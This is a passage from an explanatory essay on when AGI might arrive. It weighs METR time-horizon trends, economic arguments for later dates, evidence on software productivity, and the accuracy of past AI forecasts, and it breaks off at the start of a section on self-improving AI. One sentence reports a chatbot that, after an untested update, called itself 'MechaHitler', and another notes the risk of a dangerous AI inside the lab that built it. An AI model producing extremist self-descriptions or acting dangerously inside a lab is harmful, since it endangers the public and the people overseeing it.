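The chance of self-improvement is not the same as the chance of AGI, since an AI might be able to train its successor and still be poor at other work. If Clark's 60% is right and such a system has a two-in-three chance of leading to AGI by the end of 2029, the chance of AGI before 2030 by this route is 40%, about the same as the Metaculus crowd's figure. A forecaster who thinks AGI before 2030 is likely must therefore expect either that self-improvement will come sooner than Clark first estimated, or that it will almost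 always lead to AGI quickly.

### From twelve hours to a working year

A simpler argument for an early date needs only METR's time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the main data points. In March 2023, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a programmer four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

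A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long as 12 hours, or about 7.4 doublings. Starting from March 2026, that many doublings would take until August 2028 if each takes four months, and until mid-2030 if each takes seven. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, including the ends of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 and the later measurement of Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours. The last row uses a level that the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra considered plausible for the end of 2026.

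| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, March 2026 | 7.4 | August 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 5 hours, March 2026 (low end) | 8.6 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 66 hours, March 2026 (high end) | 4.9 | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 100 hours, December 2026 | 4.3 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |

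The Mythos Preview measurement barely changes the dates, because it is close to the trend from March. In November METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This growth supports the extrapolation, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of their update that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

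Errors in the horizon itself have a limited effect on the timeline. In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, the true doubling time could be different.

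*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) raises another difficulty. It uses results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks become for AIs as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was therefore easier than it looked. But growth since o1 has been above this range, and faster. The horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the doubling time was just under five months.

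It is harder to say whether this pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. This is because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and they cannot keep doing so once that share is large. If the doubling time rose from four months to seven at the end of 2026, the time horizon would reach a working year in late 2029. Even so, the essay's median estimate is three years until AGI.

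### Why a year-long horizon is not yet AGI

An AI with a one-year 50% horizon would still fail half of the year-long tasks it attempted. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, the 80% horizon of an AI with a one-year 50% horizon would be ten weeks or less. A company could still find such an AI extremely useful. It could, for instance, run several attempts at a task and keep the best, but it would need a way to recognise which attempt had worked.

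Most of the tasks are also in software. If horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen remained 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, an AI with a software horizon of one working year would have a horizon of only 20 to 50 hours for such work.

It is also unclear what a measured one-year horizon would mean. In the version of the task suite that METR released in January 2026, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the others. Timing people on year-long projects would be slow and very expensive, and such projects tend to change as people learn what is needed.

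AGI could also arrive before AI systems reach a year-long time horizon. Few employees work for a year without feedback, so an AI that is reliable for a week at a time, across all fields, might do most intellectual work with ordinary supervision. The year-long threshold of 2,000 hours is a convenient round number, and the AI Futures Project has questioned whether any finite time horizon corresponds to its Automated Coder.

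### Tests of judgement

The main objection to an early date is that performance on checkable tasks overstates AI's general ability. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work supports this objection, as do METR's November tests, which included tasks that require judgement. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

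For people who expect AGI before 2030, AI's failure to design evaluations is a more serious problem than its poor performance in philosophy. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, which they expect AI to automate first. They think AI can learn subjects like philosophy afterwards, so weakness there would not trouble them.

Their best reply comes from another test, P-Zero Research's TasteVal, which gives AI eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and compares its results with those of 24 experts from leading companies. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The test's measure of research taste has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, which NDTV reports as one of Clark's reasons for his earlier date. He also cites recent mathematical results by AI that look creative.

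They can also point to progress on real work. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. So the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam found much slower growth at 80% success, which suggests that the agents can attempt longer tasks but are not becoming reliable at them nearly as quickly.

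The TasteVal and METR results can be reconciled because the tests measure different skills. TasteVal gives the AI a problem and measures how well it designs experiments and interprets the results, while METR's test required the models to work out for themselves what was worth measuring. AI may therefore already be better than many experts at investigating a question but still poor at finding a good one.

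How much this delays AGI depends on how many people are needed to supply research questions. If a few hundred researchers can direct hundreds of thousands of AI agents, research could speed up enormously without full automation, and AGI before 2030 remains plausible. But if good questions come mainly from people who have worked through the details themselves, the agents will often wait for direction or pursue projects not worth finishing. AGI would then not arrive until AI can choose problems well, and no trend yet shows when that will happen.

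## The case for a later date or gradual change

Some researchers expect AGI, but not until the 2040s or later. Others think its date matters little, because the economy will take decades to absorb even very capable AI. The two views often appear together, but they rest on different evidence, and one could be wrong even if the other is right. The survey medians near mid-century give some support to a late date. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, makes the economic argument for a late date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for gradual change.

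### Automation across the whole economy

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (April 2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, or around 2045, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. This milestone is close to AGI because most remote work is intellectual, but it would come later than AGI if AI must have actually taken over the jobs, not just be able to do them.

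No benchmark measures how close AI is to replacing remote workers, so he looked at Nvidia's revenue, which reflects what companies of all kinds spend on AI chips. He estimated the revenue that full automation would bring as follows:

1. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.
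3. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.

He expected growth to slow long before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In the forecast he found most plausible, the growth rate of AI revenue falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

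The slowdown has not started. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, as Xinhua reports in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is an annual rate of $463 billion. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in spring 2032. If growth starts to slow now as Erdil expected, revenue will reach that level in about 2046. A year and a half of very fast growth has hardly moved either date, and the disagreement is still about when the slowdown begins.

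Nvidia's revenue could overstate or understate how much work AI does. Its customers buy chips in the hope of future income, so their spending may grow faster than the work AI does. AI might also do all remote work for much less than people now earn, in which case Nvidia's revenue could stay below $20 trillion.

Erdil doubts that AI will be so cheap at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well, and assumes that replacing remote workers will initially take at least as much computing as their brains perform. By his rough estimate of one brain's computing power, all of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million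 people. After 20 more years of falling prices, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

The TasteVal result is evidence against the cost argument for a later date, since Opus 5.5 beat the human experts at a small fraction of their cost. The test covers only AI development, but that is the field where low costs would most favor an early date.

Erdil also doubts that AI research can race ahead of everything else. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that research needs chips and data as well as ideas. He gave only a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He does expect a dramatic acceleration eventually, but he thinks AI will first automate work across the economy, and the extra output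 will then pay for more chips, data and research.

His forecast for that acceleration is later still. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett says Erdil generally expected slower progress than anyone else at the organisation.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed by October 2026 is a serious problem for this order of events. Erdil expected that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, which it plainly has not done. A twofold speedup is far short of tenfold, so his main doubt about an intelligence explosion still stands. However, he gave his dates before this evidence and most of the progress in AI agents.

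### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread the way electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that they expect these effects to be slow even if AI itself keeps improving rapidly. They said the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025.

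Narayanan described four stages in a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026):

- **Methods.** Researchers build more capable models. This stage is moving fast.
- **Products.** Companies turn models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
- **Early adoption.** Users learn what works. Many programmers first accepted whatever code an AI produced, and later learned to supervise it.
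- **Adaptation.** Organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan expects this to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

His main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which also required new ways of training and hiring workers. That took about 40 years.

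Narayanan thinks unreliability is one reason companies cannot simply hand work over to AI. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may succeed every time on the same 70%, in which case a company can use it for those. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on most benchmarks. His team tested models released over about two years by three leading companies and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

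Real-world testing also takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how an agent that books travel has to fail in real use before it can learn from those failures, and customers may not want to take part in the testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety rules already slow the use of AI in high-stakes work such as medicine. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a hugely influential website released an untested update to its built-in AI, which then called itself "MechaHitler". This is a weak counterexample to a claim about medicine, because a regulator can keep medical devices off the market. But it does show that companies may skip precautions when no regulator can stop them, as is the case for much of the research inside AI companies.

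None of this gives a date for AGI. Narayanan thinks AGI is in one sense already here, because today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades without further improvement.

### More code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to test the argument because programmers adopted AI early and face few legal barriers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task alone.

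The researchers could not assign the tools at random, so they paired each adopter with a similar developer who had not adopted the tool. The comparison data came from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a public trace. Developers often try new tools when they are busy, so both members of a pair had to be active at the time of adoption. The researchers then tracked the gap between them for up to 30 weeks. When they applied the same method to two tools without AI, the effects were very small, so the method probably does not create the large ones.

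The table gives the combined effect of all three generations at each step towards finished software.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

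The explanation they favour is that each step needs human effort as well as the output of the step before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If human effort at a step stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply that step's output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the supply from the previous step rises by 1%. With θ at 0.5, the limit is a gain of 26%. With θ at 0.9, output slightly more than doubles. The limit disappears if AI takes over the human part as well, so the formula describes partial automation and cannot show that full automation is far away.

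The data are also limited to public projects, and the results for agents end in December 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026. Counting releases may understate the gain, because a developer who releases a new version every month could keep to that schedule and put more into each one.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the study in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) to support what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write the code, then check it and take responsibility for it. AI has greatly sped up the writing, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If AI made writing the code instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would be finished only 1.5 times as fast.

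Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect better models to remove the other two layers, because someone has to understand what users need and companies have to answer for what they sell. But accountability is partly a choice, so their view of it is as much a recommendation as a forecast. They want norms and laws to keep people in charge, while a company under pressure from competitors might prefer to let AI approve its own work.

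The effect on jobs has so far been gradual as well. New York asks companies to state whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and its layoffs accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Companies may have reasons not to report AI's role, and AI can also reduce hiring without causing layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of US software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

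### Research that does not wait for adoption

The four stages apply least well inside AI companies. A company that builds a better research agent can use it the same day, without finding customers or waiting for other industries to reorganise. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI in January 2026 as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Hyperdimensional predicted a month later that AI would expand each company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. AI could therefore become superintelligent even if the rest of the economy adapts as slowly as it did to electricity.

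Narayanan says in AI as Normal Technology that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break with the past. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks people overestimate what would follow from it. An AI that "builds its successor" might only be trying out many small changes to a design and keeping the ones that work, which software has done for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be far harder. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

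Narayanan also points to limits outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing removes that wait. This is a good reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI, because designing better algorithms does not require clinical trials.

Narayanan's argument about creativity bears more directly on AI research. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a clear test for a creative idea. In July 2026 he thought AI was nowhere close to finding the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

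In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result is more than a minor exception, because it implies two other central conjectures in the same branch of mathematics. Narayanan could answer that AI should do best in mathematics because computers can check proofs. That is true, but a computer can check a proof only after someone has found it, and mathematicians had failed for decades to find this one.

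His argument is stronger for work that has no such check. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies from August 2026 that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* describes the case studies as early evidence.

### Superintelligence as a guide to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should plan around how people use AI, because its benefits and harms appear in use. Planning for superintelligence instead tends to lead to controls on who may build or release powerful models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that such controls would gain only a few months, since models that anyone can download are close behind the best ones. They would rather spend on resilience, for example by securing the software of hospitals and power grids,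 which helps no matter which model an attacker uses.

They also doubt that superintelligence is possible in many fields. Weather is chaotic, so no system could predict it precisely a year ahead, and they suspect that many other tasks have similar limits. In other fields, they think people are limited more by their knowledge and tools than by their biology, and AI is one of those tools. They therefore think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI.

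*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. AI has since caught up in forecasting more generally. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but the trend makes it look less likely to hold.

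Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted that essay, accepts their view of the economy but thinks the risks may justify stopping companies from releasing some models. Slow adoption also gives no protection against a dangerous AI inside the company that built it, since the AI could cause harm before anyone else had adopted it.

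### What would count against these views by 2030

Nvidia's revenue is a simple test of the later date. If it doubles every year until November 2030, it will reach an annual rate of about $7.4 trillion. If growth slows as Erdil expected, it will reach about $2.1 trillion. A result near the higher figure would be strong evidence against a median date in the 2040s, provided that Nvidia's customers were earning back what they spent. A few months of tenfold faster algorithmic progress on a nearly fixed stock of chips would be even stronger evidence.

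Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid progress in capabilities to have slow effects, so rapid adaptation could refute them but more capable models could not. If by 2030 large companies in several industries let AI decide what to make and approve the result without human review, and failed no more often than before, a process they expect to take decades would have taken a few years. In software, releases and use would be growing about as fast as the amount of code.

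The tests could also have opposite results. For example, AI might outperform the best human researchers in 2028 while most offices in 2030 still work much as they do today. Erdil would then have been wrong about how hard AI research is to automate, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the economy.

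## How well past AI forecasts have held up

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until its date arrives, but most forecasters have also made predictions about the next year or two. Checking those predictions gives some idea of who tends to expect too much or too little progress, and by how much.

### Eighteen months of predictions

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and Todd himself, who had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. They covered benchmark scores, time horizons, company revenue and the use of AI at work.

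Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems, were far too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

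The largest miss was in mathematical research. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as prominent as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Many of these errors may have the same cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who expected the faster trend to last would have done well on most of the questions, so doing well on them is closer to making one correct prediction than dozens of independent ones.

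Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which asked about 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Researchers did worse when the survey was repeated in 2022. They expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours thinks it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or early 2027. Its announcement of the submission was more confident, saying that the company expected such systems by then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, points out this inconsistency. Greenblatt treated the forecast as a 50% chance and put his own estimate at 6%.

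Powerful AI is a higher standard than AGI because it must match or surpass the best people. The table compares the main parts of Anthropic's description with AI in late 2026.

| Property | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Arguably true in mathematics, but not shown across most disciplines |
| Uses a remote worker's tools better than the best people | Can use the tools, but METR found far shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software |
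| Works alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks | Often manages hours, and sometimes much longer on software that is easy to check |
| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies | Typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes |

Greenblatt turned the description into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

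AI did not pass the first test in November 2026. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The other two tests require similar independence across many more fields, so AI very probably fails them too.

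The forecast could still come true in early 2027, but Anthropic's chief executive already seems to expect a later date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that another year or two of scaling would probably produce powerful AI, or between mid-2027 and mid-2028. His March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months was too early. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened by that autumn, but by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

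Greenblatt's forecasts were too cautious. He extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had reached both by May. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt also expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, far below METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic.

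Progress still fell well short of what he thought Anthropic's date required, which was for AI to usually succeed by September 2026 at engineering tasks that take people many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of research tasks that take four to eight hours. The tasks and companies differ, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

### The pace of AI 2027

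*AI 2027* contains enough specific predictions for its authors to estimate how quickly events are following it. If a change takes twice as long as in the scenario, its pace is 50%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the forecasters averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gave 75%. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they chose the less flattering figure as their headline.

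The scenario predicted some developments too early and others too late. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its political predictions have been further off. In the scenario, China had merged its AI efforts by mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this in August.

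In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up AI research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The actual speedup may since have caught up with that schedule. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate for Anthropic as several months ahead of it, but the comparison is loose because METR measured how quickly the models improved overall, while the *AI 2027* figure covers only progress in algorithms.

The scenario's boldest prediction is that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The predictions graded so far cover earlier years, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether such a fast takeoff is possible.

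### Medians that move both ways

After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its *AI 2027* forecast by years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that the articles compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median. The median is usually later, because AGI could take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive in the past. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the mode was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

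Even so, both medians moved later in 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The table shows them alongside the Metaculus median for general AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – | – |
| 2020 | About 2050, then 2030 | – | About 2070 |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – |
| Early 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | About 2031 |
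| Early 2026 | End of 2030 | January 2035 | 2033 |
| April to mid-2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | November 2030 |

Some of the early figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, comes from a 30% chance he gave for 2040, and his 2030 forecast was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI.

Between December 2022 and January 2026, the time remaining until Kokotajlo's median forecast date for AGI grew slightly, from about four and a half years to almost five.

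In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median later, partly because he had become convinced that a large gap would remain between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He moved it earlier again in early 2026, partly because time horizons were growing faster. According to the AI Futures Project, he was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That cut was a judgement about how much ability an Automated Coder needs, which cannot be determined from time-horizon data alone.

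Greenblatt also lowered his forecast and then raised it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he nearly doubled his chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

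### All tasks and all occupations

Changing the wording of a question can move the median forecast much more than a year of developments in AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, 69 years later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median date for all tasks moved by 13 years.

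*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that automating occupations takes longer because companies also have to deploy the machines. This explanation doesn't fit the survey question, which, according to AI Impacts, is about when machines *could be built* that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, in which society would still want humans, or may not have thought the question through.

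The word "occupation" may make people think of a whole career, with its responsibilities and relationships, while "task" suggests something small and well defined. If so, neither date reflects a settled belief about AGI, and their average would not either. The 2047 median is useful for comparison with earlier answers to the same question, but much less useful as an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

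### Who makes the forecasts

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work at an AI company or spend their free time forecasting AI. Company leaders also have money at stake. Superforecasters have less reason to favour an early date, but they earned their reputation by forecasting political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. 80,000 Hours doubts that their skill carries over to a technology with no precedent.

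Correcting for this kind of selection is difficult. In 2021, Lifland assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates, and his median forecast was 2060. By April 2025, it was 2031. Insiders may also expect AGI sooner because they have seen more evidence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic until it examined the company's internal data.

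Forecasters of all kinds also seem overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. About 90% of the ranges should therefore have been right, but on how well AI would do in programming contests, they were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be, whatever the answer.

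### From benchmarks to AGI

Some groups have predicted benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were close on three of the other four benchmarks, but underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

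This success doesn't show that their dates for AGI are right. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected them later. Lifland and Erdil, for instance, disagree mostly about how much benchmark progress matters for AGI, so both could predict next year's scores correctly while their dates for AGI differ by decades.

The same forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The writer Richard Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but the social upheaval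 that many of them also predicted has not yet come.

### How much weight a date can bear

Careful forecasters often move their medians by two years or more within twelve months, so forecasts of 2029 and 2032 are barely different. A 15-year gap is more meaningful, provided both forecasts use the same definition of AGI.

The recent record also supports moving the dates given by superforecasters and academic researchers somewhat earlier, and those given by company leaders somewhat later. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI in roughly two years. If events moved at 70% to 90% of the forecast pace, as they have for *AI 2027*, it would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. If it took three times as long as forecast, the slow end of Todd's range for company leaders, it would arrive in early 2031.

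These corrections come from a period when the faster trend continued. They would be much too small if growth in compute slowed sharply or AGI needed a new idea, and too large if AI began to speed up its own development much more than it already has.

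## How AI that improves AI could reach superintelligence quickly

AI could reach superintelligence quickly if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Economists have a standard model of this balance, first used to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, the model shows which quantities determine whether progress accelerates or fades. Some of the available measurements of those quantities imply that progress would accelerate, while others imply that it would fade.

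### A larger workforce on the same chips

Chan and colleagues describe the software-driven loop roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do more of a company's research. The company can run many copies at once, so its research workforce grows.
2. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code.
3. These improvements produce AI that is better at research, or that needs less computing power to do the same research. The company puts it to work immediately on the chips it already has, and the workforce grows again.

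Older technologies also have feedback loops. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, but people have still had to do much of the designing. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI software speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model writes. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction,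 which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate assumes an AI as good as a top researcher will need no more computing power than current models. If it needs a hundred times as much for a day's work, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 200,000. The estimate also assumes OpenAI would use all the chips it could run its models on for research, leaving none for its customers. Even so, a company could probably have far more AI researchers than human ones.

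The number of AIs doing research would also grow quickly. The price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers within eight months to just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, so growth on a fixed set of chips would be slower.

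A hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times as fast, because some would duplicate each other's work and all would be looking for ideas that earlier researchers had missed.

### The equations

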